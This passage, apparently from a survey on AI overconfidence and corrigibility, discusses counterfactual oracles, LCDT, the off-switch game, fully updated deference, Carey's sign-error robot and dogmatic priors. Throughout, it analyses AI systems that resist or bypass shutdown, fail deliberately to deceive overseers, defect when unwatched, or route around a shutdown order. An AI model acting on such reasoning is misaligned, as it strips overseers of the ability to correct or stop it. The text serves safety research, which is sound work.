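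An oracle with accurate beliefs is not surprised when somebody reads its message, unlike one that is certain nobody will. But if its operators left it running, it would still care only about worlds where the noise had overwritten its message. After seeing people respond to the message, it would plan for the possibility that the noise had happened to produce an identical one. It would do so even though the chance of a match is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for a message of 100 binary digits, because its actions could affect its reward only in that case. The operators can avoid this problem by shutting the oracle down before anyone reads the message.

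*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the oracle's answers are erased only in the model it uses for planning. People can then read every answer, but without real erasures, they can't check whether the oracle correctly predicts what happens when an answer goes unread.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that in machine learning an erasure means choosing an episode for training. Dai thinks several dangers remain. For example, an oracle might foresee that a hostile government or AI will take over the scoring, and answer to suit that future scorer. A reader added that if several groups each run an oracle with a separate random device, the oracles can learn from one another's published forecasts and still become manipulative.

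Dai at first expected automatic scoring to rule out cheating, but later saw that an oracle might escape and alter the outcome it was supposed to predict. Designers would need a system that tries to be accurate while acting as if it had no influence over the right answer. Training may not easily produce such an unnatural agent.

### Cutting other agents out of the plan

An AI that uses lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) similarly acts as if it cannot affect any other agent's choices. Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, propose it as a way to prevent deception. They doubt that anyone can define deception precisely enough to forbid it, so they try to rule out a broader class of behaviour that includes it. An AI usually deceives people to change what they do, and it has no reason to do so if it ignores its effect on their choices.

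LCDT is a modified form of causal decision theory. An agent using the ordinary theory draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and judges an action by following the arrows forward from its own choice. In LCDT, the graph must also mark which points are choices by agents. The LCDT agent traces every path from its current choice to another agent's choice, or to one of its own later choices, and cuts the last arrow in the path.

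Each of those choices now needs a probability that doesn't depend on what the agent does. The agent calculates this probability by averaging over a fixed prior for its own action. Suppose a robot wants to get through a door, and a person will open it with probability 0.9 if the robot asks and 0.05 if it doesn't. If the robot's prior for asking is 0.2, it expects the person to open the door with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.22, whether it asks or not. Asking takes effort and seems to achieve nothing, so the robot doesn't ask.

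The cuts apply only while the agent makes a decision. Its model of the world still has all the arrows, and the agent can keep learning how people really respond to it.

### What LCDT prevents

Shimi and Hubinger test the theory on a problem called iterated imitation. In each round, the agent earns a reward for choosing the same action as a person, and in every round but the last it knows what the person will do. In the last round, the person copies the agent if the agent was wrong in every earlier round, and otherwise chooses at random between two actions.

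Suppose there are ten early rounds worth 1 each and a final round worth 100. An agent that matches the person throughout earns 10 plus an even chance of the 100, for an average of 60. One that deliberately fails the first ten rounds earns nothing in them but is certain to win the 100. An agent using ordinary causal decision theory would therefore fail on purpose. This is a simple form of deception, since the agent hides its ability to influence the person later. An LCDT agent removes the causal links between its early choices and the person's final one from its model. It then expects the same chance of winning the 100 either way, so it takes the extra 1 in each early round.

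In another test, the agent doesn't know whether it is in training, where an overseer watches it, or in deployment, where nobody does. Defecting earns 1 in training and ends the run, but earns 4 in deployment. An ordinary planner does better if it cooperates some of the time, so that it can sometimes reach deployment and defect there. An LCDT agent ignores its effect on the overseer and always defects.

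Shimi and Hubinger consider this apparent failure a success because the agent reveals its bad incentive while people can still correct it. In the comments, Hubinger says the aim is an agent that misbehaves in deployment only if it also misbehaves in training. The designers still have to notice the misbehaviour and find a way to change it.

An LCDT agent also has no incentive to rewrite itself, because it ignores its influence on its own later choices. For the same reason, it has no incentive to preserve itself. One reader imagined an agent that deletes itself to free disk space because it assumes its future self will produce the same output regardless. Hubinger replied that the agent would do this in training too, where designers could see it.

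### What LCDT costs

An agent that can't ask a person to open a door is hard to use. If a person sets the agent's reward by approving or rejecting its work, the agent treats its work as having no effect on the approval, so every action looks equally good. It can do better when the reward comes from a sensor that its model does not classify as an agent.

Another objection is that the cuts make the agent's predictions incoherent. Suppose a person is flying a kite and the agent considers burning it. In the agent's graph, the kite burns but the probabilities of the person's choices stay the same, so the agent expects the person to keep steering a kite that no longer exists. Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes the person as miming with an invisible kite, and notes that the calculation will still produce a score for burning the kite, but the score may be nonsense.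 The agent might also do people enormous harm for a tiny gain if the harm reached them only through their own choices.

Hubinger accepted the incoherence because it arises only when the agent makes a decision and does not affect what the agent learns. That protects the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, but the agent still acts on the incoherent predictions.

The guarantee also depends on the model labeling people as agents. If it describes a person as a collection of cells or mechanical parts, and labels none of them as an agent, LCDT cuts no links and doesn't prevent the AI from deceiving that person. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge this, and hope that an AI could learn to label agents as people do, which would err on the safe side because people tend to see agents where there are none.

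Even when the labels are correct, an LCDT agent can get around the person. If somebody is about to press one of two buttons, the agent can swap the wires behind the buttons, which changes what the choice does without influencing the choice itself. A reply in the comments argued that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, so an overseer could catch it. The reader who raised the problem pointed out that the agent would have no reason to reveal the swap either. If designers train away the tricks they notice, the tricks they miss will remain.

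LCDT also interferes with multi-step plans, because the agent treats its own future choices as fixed. Suppose starting a factory costs 1 today and brings in 10 if the agent works on it tomorrow. The agent assigns that work a fixed prior probability q, so starting is worth 10q − 1. If q is below 0.1, the agent never starts, and it would be just as unwilling to gather information for later use. If q is higher, it starts the factory and can again plan for the long term. Shimi and Hubinger concede that it is unclear how to set this prior, although it makes no difference in their test problems.

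### Using LCDT agents as simulators

Shimi and Hubinger answer most of these complaints by saying that an LCDT agent should simulate something that can pursue projects in the world, instead of pursuing any itself. Their main candidate is HCH, an idealised person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. The agent's reward depends on how closely its next output matches what HCH would do. No other agent's choice lies between the output and the reward, so there is no causal link for LCDT to cut.

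A simulator could even ask somebody to open a door if the simulated person would have asked. It would do so to match the simulation, not because it expected the door to open. It would likewise have no reason to make people more predictable to make its later predictions easier.

Safety then depends on what the agent simulates. Shimi and Hubinger recognise that a faithful simulation of a deceiver will produce deceptive output. An accurate simulation of a person may also contain parts that count as agents. LCDT would then ignore any effect that ran through those parts, so the agent would misjudge how to improve its own simulation. Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern and suggested that the agent might simulate people without creating agents inside itself, but nobody has shown that this can be done efficiently.

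### What each design neglects

Holtman observes that LCDT breaks the last link in a chain of influence on people, while the unread oracle breaks the first. Adding a campsite outside the barrier to the flood example makes the practical difference easier to see. A warning carries a penalty of 0.5 and, if there is a flood, prevents a loss of 4, but only because the campers hear it and decide to leave.

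| Agent | Its probability of a flood | Builds the barrier | Warns the campers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Certain there will be no flood | 0 | No | No |
| Constant reward if there is a flood | 0.3 | No | No |
| LCDT | 0.3 | Yes | No |

The constant-reward agent neglects everything about one event. A designer can choose which event that is and make someone else responsible for it, just as the engineer who reads the agent's forecast can build the barrier. The arrangement fails if nobody takes responsibility for the event.

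An LCDT agent prepares for floods, fires and broken machines, but never by warning, persuading or asking anyone. If its prior for giving a warning is high, it expects the campers to be nearly as likely to leave when it says nothing as they would be after a warning, so it may count on them to save themselves.

The unread oracle ignores how its answers affect the people who read them. It may truthfully answer that a bank has a 60 per cent chance of still being solvent on Friday, and publishing that answer may cause a run that ruins the bank on Thursday. The oracle did not intend the run, but it had no reason to avoid it, because its reward never depends on what happens after people read its answer. For the same reason, its operators can't ask it what effect an answer will have, so they have to judge that themselves before they publish.

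## A robot certain of its objective, and its off switch

The flood agent and the unread oracle disregard events in the world. A robot can also be certain about its own task, and in particular that its next action is what its human wants. If that belief is false, someone may need to stop the robot, but a robot that is certain of it expects to gain nothing from letting them.

### The off-switch game

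Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this belief in a simple game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that would be worth U to the human. The human knows U but cannot write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot's goal is to get the best result for the human, and it has three options:

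- It can act at once, for instance by disabling its off switch first. The human gets U.
- It can switch itself off. The human gets 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

A rational human lets the robot go ahead only if U is at least zero, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. A robot that decides alone acts if the average value of U is positive and otherwise switches itself off, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is the difference:

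gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the robot thinks U is equally likely to be 3 or −1. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Deferring to the human is worth 1.5, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. Whenever the average of U is positive, the gain from deferring equals the average harm the human prevents.

The gain is never negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both U > 0 and U < 0, however confident it is that the action is good. But the gain shrinks as the robot becomes surer, and it is 0 when the robot is certain. For example, if the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with a mean of 1, the gain is 0.40 when the standard deviation is 2 and 0.08 when it is 1.

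Even if the robot doesn't know U exactly, it gains nothing by deferring when it assigns zero probability to the action being harmful. For example, it might be unsure only whether the action is worth 1 or 100.

### A human who sometimes errs

A robot certain of its objective is indifferent between acting and deferring to a perfectly rational human, so a designer could still hope that it defers. The designer loses that hope if the robot has any doubt that the human is perfectly rational.

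Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the human to make the wrong choice with some probability. In the simplest case, this error rate, ε, is the same for good and bad actions. Let the average harm be E[max(−U, 0)] and the average benefit be E[max(U, 0)]. Then

value of deferring − value of acting = (1 − ε) × average harm − ε × average benefit

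The human prevents most of the harm, but also mistakenly prevents some of the benefit. Deferring is better than acting when ε is below the average harm divided by the sum of the average harm and the average benefit. The table gives this limit for a normally distributed belief with a mean of 1.

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Probability that the action is harmful | Gain from deferring to a perfect human | Highest error rate at which the robot defers |
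|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 0 (certain) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a robot is certain that an action is worth 1 and thinks the human errs one time in a hundred. It values deferring to the human at 0.99 and acting at 1, so it acts.

A refusal would not lower the certain robot's probability of 1 either. The robot would attribute every refusal to human error, much as the agent with the broken shutdown link blamed its sensor. If a less certain robot starts with a probability of 0.99 that the action is good and thinks the human errs 5 per cent of the time, one refusal lowers that probability to 0.84, and a second, independent refusal lowers it to 0.22.

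Sometimes the robot is right to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool. They also warn designers against making a robot as unsure as possible to keep it obedient. In their simulations, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Exaggerated uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

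A confident robot can stop deferring well before it reaches certainty. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an AI assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answers are reliable. Rob therefore does better to book without asking if it thinks her answers mislead it more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, which could happen because she might be lying or deceiving herself, or because Rob might mishear her.

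Rob would still be willing to listen to Alice, but it could learn from her answer without obeying it. At an error rate of 2 per cent, a refusal lowers the probability that she would like the hotel from 0.9 to about 0.16. Rob would book the hotel anyway, because it expects a gain of 45 if she likes it and a loss of only 5 if she doesn't.

A designer might try to restore deference by also making the AI certain that people never give misleading answers. Neth rejects this because many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, require an accurate picture of human psychology, and because false models of people can themselves cause failures of deference. Another problem is that if Rob is sure both that Alice wants the hotel and that she never misleads it, it gives her refusal probability zero. If she then refuses, Bayes' rule produces 0/0, and Rob's updated beliefs are undefined.

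Neth adds that the case for deferring assumes a standard kind of reasoner. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcome, or that doubt they will update by Bayes' rule, are sometimes better off by their own standards if they refuse free information.

### A human who knows less than the robot

Even a human who never makes a mistake may lack information that the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each player see only part of the situation. In their example, an AI assistant has some code that would delete files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely. If nobody runs the code, the result is 0. Otherwise it is as follows:

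| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, the best the person can do is approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs older code without asking and defers only when the code is new, the person still approves only on version 2.0, and the average rises to 1.75. Under the best joint policy, the assistant therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though both want the same thing and the person is perfectly rational.

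Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving people more information does not reliably make the AI defer more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always defers when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person knows the full number, the assistant stops deferring for one type of code. The person can now make better use of the cases where the assistant does defer, so the assistant gets better results by deferring less often.

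If an AI can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. This is not guaranteed when the AI can send only a limited set of messages, and adding one more possible message can make it defer less.

### A robot that learns from orders

The robot in the off-switch game makes one decision. A robot that works for someone over a long period can use their orders to learn what they want, and this gives it less reason to obey.

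*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that learns what the human wants with one that follows every order. In each round, the human orders one of several actions, and the learning robot estimates how much the human cares about each feature of an action. It then takes the action that scores best on its estimate, even if the human ordered a different one. Milli and colleagues prove that if the learning robot starts with a correct prior and a correct model of the human's errors, it does at least as well on average as the obedient robot, and better if the human is not perfectly rational. As it learns, it disobeys more often, until it follows an order only when the ordered action is the best one available.

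This advantage depends on the robot's model. In simulations with ten features, robots whose models lacked some features that mattered to the human obeyed too little, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than the obedient robot. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features in a robot's model.

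Their simplest illustration has three actions, whose scores on two features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The robot assumes that an action's value is a weighted sum of its scores. The third action is best if the two weights add up to a positive number, and the first is best if they add up to a negative number. No weights make the middle action better than both of the others, so the robot will never follow an order to take it. If the middle action were "stop", the robot would never stop when told to, even if it were very unsure about the weights.

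### Fully updated deference

An AI might also resist shutdown now because it anticipates what it will learn later. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this argument. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the research programme of Stuart Russell, who helped invent the off-switch game.

In Arbital's example, an AI initially considers three objectives equally likely to be right. It starts to favour the first, then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It infers that the first objective is wrong and that the other two are now equally likely. If it believes the programmers know which is right, it may prefer to shut down and leave the work to them.

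Suppose a compromise between the two remaining objectives would score 30 on either, while people working without the AI would score 60 on the right one. Shutting down is then better than compromising. But the AI could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which objective is right, and then pursue that objective. If this would score 90, it is the AI's best plan, even if the delay lowers the score to 70.

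It is hard to close off this option by making the AI believe it has nothing more to learn. The AI defers because it thinks people's behaviour depends on the right objective, and that same connection lets it learn the objective by watching them. If nothing it could observe would show which objective is right, the AI would eventually maximise the average of the remaining objectives, weighted by their probabilities, just as it would if that average were its fixed goal.

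*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) similarly contrasts an agent that treats its goal as settled, for which human oversight is a disadvantage, with one that is unsure of its goal and can prefer to defer to humans.

How much people lose when a fully informed AI stops deferring depends on what it has learned. If it has learned the right objective, stopping it would usually be a mistake. Arbital accepts that designers could let the AI learn if they knew how to write a prior that reliably led to the right objective. The off switch matters because nobody knows how to write such a prior, and an AI with the wrong one can study all the evidence and still settle on an objective that people would reject.

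### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, demonstrates this weakness in a game with numbers. The off-switch game belongs to a family of models called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is.

In Carey's game, a number θ is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The robot can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The robot can learn about θ from the human's orders. In 90 per cent of cases, the robot has the correct formula for the reward. In the other 10 per cent, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot thinks the risky option is worth 2 + 52θ.

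The faulty robot always takes the risky option, because it expects a payoff of either 2 or 54 from that option and only 1 from the safe one. Half the time θ is 1 and the result is −50. This happens in 5 per cent of all games and contributes −2.5 to the average payoff. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human cannot make up the loss. Even with the best orders, the game is worth about −1.05, so no policy makes it worth playing.

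Carey then lets the human order the robot to shut down after it has chosen the risky option but before the result. Shutting down gives a reward of 0, but the faulty robot still expects at least 2 from carrying on, so the order doesn't help. According to the robot's formula, a human would never have a good reason to stop it, so it can only explain the order as one of the random mistakes it expects people to make less than 1 per cent of the time.

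As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend, the faulty robot is uncertain about what the human wants, but its uncertainty covers only θ. It assigns zero probability to the correct formula, so nothing the human does can lead it to the truth. Uncertainty makes a robot correctable only if the truth is among the possibilities it considers. Carey thinks such errors are realistic because designers can't program a robot to reason over every possible world and set of values, and will have to rely on approximations.

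A robot that checks its own model may also miss the error. Milli and colleagues propose that a robot obey a first batch of orders, ten in their simulation, and test whether its model can explain them. If it can't, the robot goes on obeying. This worked well in simulations where the robot's model lacked some features. Carey's counterexample is a robot whose model treats two actions as the same. The human always orders the better of the two, and the robot predicts every order perfectly because it sees only one action. It passes the test, starts to act on its own, and takes the worse action every time. If the better action is shutting down, the robot permanently ignores orders to shut down.

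### A fixed response to the shutdown order

Carey's alternative is to hard-code the response, so that the robot shuts down whenever it is ordered to, whatever it believes about the reward. The human can now order the safe option first, then order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one anyway. A robot with the correct formula obeys the first order and earns 1. A faulty robot disobeys it and is shut down, which earns 0. The game's expected value is now 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

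The human can do better still by allowing the risky option whenever θ is 0, which raises the value to 1.45. That is exactly 2.5 more than the best the human could do without the rule. The rule removes the whole loss from the catastrophe without correcting the faulty formula.

But the rule works only if the human has a chance to give the order. Carey next gives the robot a route to the risky reward that bypasses the stage at which the human can shut it down. The faulty robot knows that the rule would force it to obey and that people sometimes give orders by mistake, so it takes the bypass. The average result is again a loss of 2.5, so the game is not worth playing. For a rule of action to work, the robot must be unable to rewrite it and must also be unable, or have no reason, to avoid the situations it covers.

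Carey considers two ways to remove that reason by changing the reward. The first gives the robot a large bonus for shutting down. The faulty robot then no longer avoids shutdown, but the correct robot shuts down too, and the human gets nothing from either. The second is a simple version of utility indifference, Armstrong's method of compensating an agent for an event. When the robot is shut down, it receives the reward it expected from carrying on. Whether the human can stop the robot then depends on trivial details. If the bypass gives the robot slightly less reward than the ordinary route, it stays on the ordinary route and the human can stop it. If the bypass gives slightly more, perhaps because the robot can reuse the parts of the shutdown button, it takes the bypass.

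Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little of the system as possible. It should need only one small module to work correctly. That module should be simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, and able to override the robot's actions even when the prior, the reward and the list of actions contain serious errors. The rest of the robot should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks researchers could describe such a system within the CIRL framework, but does not construct one.

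The robot's incentives are the harder part. Even if the module's code is verified, a capable robot with a wrong objective might still find it worthwhile to keep the shutdown order from reaching the module.

### Deference as a goal of its own

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to supply the missing incentive by making deference part of what the agent maximises. The agent's score is a weighted sum of five terms, which reward deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The deference term is +1 if the agent waits for the human and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off. If B is the largest size that the task reward can have, positive or negative, the weights must satisfy

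deference weight > truth weight + ½ × caution weight + B × task weight

Waiting instead of acting raises the deference part of the score by twice the deference weight. That is more than the robot could gain from the task by acting, since the task reward can vary by at most 2B. The robot will therefore wait even if it is certain that its action is good and that the human is about to refuse by mistake.

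Nayebi proves that the agent defers no matter what each side can observe or how often the human errs, so the result also covers the partially observable game. In the file example, the assistant would wait even with older code, and the average result would fall from 1.75 to 1. Another theorem extends the approach to agents that act over many steps and create other agents.

Nayebi proves that obedience and a good outcome can each occur without the other. The agent does people no net harm on average if they switch it off whenever they expect its action to turn out worse than shutting down, and if shutting down is not itself harmful on average.

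Nayebi also considers an agent that has learned the five terms imperfectly. The probability that it fails to defer, lies or does something irreversible is at most a constant multiplied by a measure of its errors. That measure includes the largest error in the agent's total score for any possible course of events. If the agent learned the deference term with its sign reversed, the formula would give an upper limit of more than 4, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Designers can therefore keep the agent obedient without getting all human values right, but they still have to get the deference term nearly right for every possible course of events.

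In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that sets a similar order of priorities for its own models. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The requirements are written as absolute, but a model that learns them in training acquires only a tendency to comply, which is closer to Nayebi's learned terms than to Carey's separate module.

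### Certainty in a belief and certainty in a rule

A designer who wants a robot to stop on command can make it certain that people never press the off switch by mistake, or give it a fixed rule to stop whenever the switch is pressed. Suppose the car taking the toddler to preschool has an off switch, and the toddler presses it while playing. A car with the certain belief concludes that driving to preschool was wrong, and it may refuse to set off the next day. A car with the fixed rule stops but can still work out that the child was playing, report this to a parent, and continue when the parent tells it to.

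Both cars have stopped for no good reason, perhaps in a dangerous place. A rule that ignores the robot's beliefs ignores them even when they are right, and Milli and colleagues' results imply that the resulting loss increases with the human's error rate.

Whether the robot should accept the loss from obeying depends on how likely it is to be wrong, which a robot certain of its objective cannot estimate. Suppose the robot is certain that an action is worth 1, its designer thinks there is some chance that the action is worth −50, and the human errs 5 per cent of the time. By the robot's calculation, obeying loses 0.05 on average compared with acting alone. By the designer's, obeying is better if the chance that the action is worth −50 exceeds about one in 950. If that chance is 5 per cent, which is Carey's figure, acting alone is worth −1.55 on average and obeying is worth 0.78.

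The designer can make this calculation before switching the robot on, without knowing which of its beliefs will be false. The calculation assumes that the robot cannot avoid the order, and Carey's bypass shows how much the result depends on this assumption.

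## Beliefs short of certainty that evidence never changes

Carey's faulty robot could not learn the correct formula because its prior gave that formula a probability of zero. Following Cromwell's rule, which gives every possibility at least a little probability, would remove that obstacle. But an agent that rules nothing out may still keep a false belief for as long as it runs, either because it never does anything that would produce the relevant evidence or because it would need more evidence than it could ever receive.

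### An agent that considers every computable world

AIXI, introduced by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000, is the standard theoretical model of an agent that rules nothing out. It treats every possible environment as a computer program that takes in the agent's actions and produces observations and rewards. The prior weight of an environment is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, counting distant rewards for less. No real computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it as an ideal for comparison with practical agents.

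The length of a program depends on the programming language. The choice of language hardly matters for an agent that only makes predictions, because changing it raises the limit on the agent's number of mistakes by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice can matter a great deal for an agent that acts.

### The dogmatic prior

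Leike and Hutter's construction starts from any policy π that a computer could follow, such as staying in one corner of a room. Each ordinary environment gets a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, the twin gives it no reward from then on. They call this outcome hell, and a prior that puts most of its weight on the twins a dogmatic prior.

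Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simpler version. The twins share a weight of 1 − ε and the ordinary environments share the remaining ε, where ε is any positive number below 1, however small. Every computable environment has positive probability, so the prior obeys Cromwell's rule.

While the agent follows π, an environment and its twin give every observation the same probability. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1 at every step, and

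P(twins | history) / P(ordinary | history) = (1 − ε) / ε

however long the history is. The agent handles all its evidence correctly, but none of that evidence bears on what would happen if it left π.

The agent also has no reason to test this belief. If rewards run from 0 to 1, it expects at most ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 0 = ε from departing from π, so it follows π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

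Suppose following π is worth 0.3, departing from it would be worth 1 in an ordinary environment, and the agent gives the twins a probability of 0.99. Departing is then worth 0.01 on average, compared with 0.3 for continuing. The agent therefore never departs, and its probability for the twins is still 0.99 after a million steps. It would depart only if the expected value of following π fell below 0.01.

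The agent doesn't need to be very sure to stay in place. On these figures, any probability above 0.7 for the twins keeps it there, and if departing were worth at most 0.5, any probability above 0.4 would. The change of language can also look small, since with ε at 0.01, programs in the original language need only seven extra bits to run in the language that produces the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter consider such a language unnatural, but the one attempt they discuss to define a natural language failed.

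The agent never leaves π because the penalty it imagines would last forever. Suppose instead that leaving π cost the agent only one period's reward, after which it could return. A test would then lose 0.3 with probability 0.99. With probability 0.01, it would gain 0.7 in that period and every later one. An agent that expects to run for at least 43 periods would find the test worthwhile. Leike and Hutter note a matching exception to their result. A Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally in a class of environments where it can always return to any earlier state, provided that it plans further and further ahead.

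### What the locked-in agent does

Leike and Hutter describe an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly in a string of zeros and ones. With the wrong dogmatic prior, the agent will stick to a policy that gets only every third digit right, although guessing at random would do better. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this, because "no threat of hell can deter it".

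*AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demo of agents like AIXI, describes an experiment of this kind. The agent started in the corner of a grid and could earn rewards by exploring. Its prior gave a high probability, though less than 1, to the neighbouring squares being traps where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It lost only 1 point per step by waiting in the corner. There were no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole run and never earned a positive reward. A Bayesian learner that only watched somebody else walk around the grid would have dropped the belief.

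AIXI, like the overconfident agents at their resting points, learns to predict the results of its own policy accurately, so comparing its forecasts with those results would reveal no problem. The Legg–Hutter measure, a formal test of intelligence, might not reveal the problem either. It averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a prior. Leike and Hutter prove that under a suitable prior, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. An evaluator who shared the idle agent's prior would therefore rate that agent as almost perfectly intelligent.

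The problem can be worse for an agent that models itself as part of the world and predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that such an agent can treat its own departure from a policy as evidence that its universe has low rewards. They prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs makes exactly that policy the agent's best response. They also compare these agents with today's foundation models, which likewise predict both observations and actions but learn by adjusting their weights rather than by explicit Bayesian updating.

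### Locking in a safe policy

If a prior can hold an agent to any policy, a designer might use one to hold the agent to a safe policy. Unlike the agent that was certain of its shutdown link, the dogmatic agent never sees evidence against its belief, so it has nothing to explain away.

The red wire from Drahflow's proposal could work in the same way, without a probability of exactly 1. Suppose the AI's prior gives 0.99 to the hypothesis that physics is ordinary everywhere except at this one wire, and 0.01 to ordinary physics everywhere. Both hypotheses predict the same results for every experiment that doesn't involve the wire, so those experiments would no more change the AI's belief than if it were certain. But if somebody applied a voltage to the wire by accident and survived, the AI could correct the belief.

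However, a dogmatic prior locks in a bad policy just as firmly as a good one. If π has the agent pour waste into a river, the agent will keep doing so and never try a better alternative. The designer must therefore get π right in advance for every situation the agent may meet.

A designer who could do that might as well run the policy π directly, because Leike and Hutter prove that an agent with a suitable dogmatic prior earns within ε of what π would earn in any environment. Running π directly would also avoid the risk of the agent breaking out.

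That risk is greatest when the agent is ordered to shut down. Suppose that under π, the agent does its work and switches off when ordered, and that it earns nothing while off. Once the order arrives, following π is worth 0, which is less than ε, so the agent may resist just when the lock should hold. The designer could prevent this by giving the agent a steady reward of, say, 0.3 for being off.

The designer could leave more room for useful learning by attaching the imagined penalty to only a few actions, such as cutting the wires to the off switch, and letting the agent learn about everything else. The designer must then describe the forbidden actions correctly, and the agent will never discover a mistake in the description by trying one of them.

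### The hazards of exploration

To correct a dogmatic belief, somebody has to make the agent explore. One method is Thompson sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true, before drawing again. In the worked example, the agent would draw an ordinary environment about one time in a hundred, and would then deviate from π. The chance that it has done so at least once is 63 per cent after 100 draws and 99 per cent after 459.

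Once the agent deviates from π, any reward it earns shows that the penalty is imaginary, but if the penalty is real, the agent never earns reward again. Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the agent's expected future reward approaches the best it could get from its current situation. An agent in an inescapable trap meets this standard because no policy would do better there.

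Much research on learning agents avoids the difficulty by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop this assumption and consider agents that would become asymptotically optimal in any computable environment. They assume only that the true environment offers no way to earn almost the maximum reward forever. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event then either happens or the agent eventually becomes unable to cause it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or eventually unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent would normally have the means to destroy itself.

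The theorem covers any event, including disasters that harm people. An agent guaranteed to overcome false beliefs that an action is dangerous will also test such beliefs when they are true. BayesExp, another asymptotically optimal agent, explores whenever it expects to learn enough, and Leike and Hutter observe that it must sometimes take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

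Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, who chooses some of the agent's actions. Their agent, Mentee, is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. In a simple environment with irreversible mistakes, it outperformed both a weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

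In the worked example, a mentor could correct the agent's belief by departing from π once. Always following π would leave the belief unchanged, so the mentor has to know which departures are safe. Meulemans and colleagues call safe exploration past dogmatic beliefs "a critical open challenge".

### Pascal's mugging

The dogmatic agent would give up its belief after one or two good tests. A designer could also have an agent assign a hypothesis such a low probability that no number of tests would be enough to change its belief, and there is a serious reason to consider doing so.

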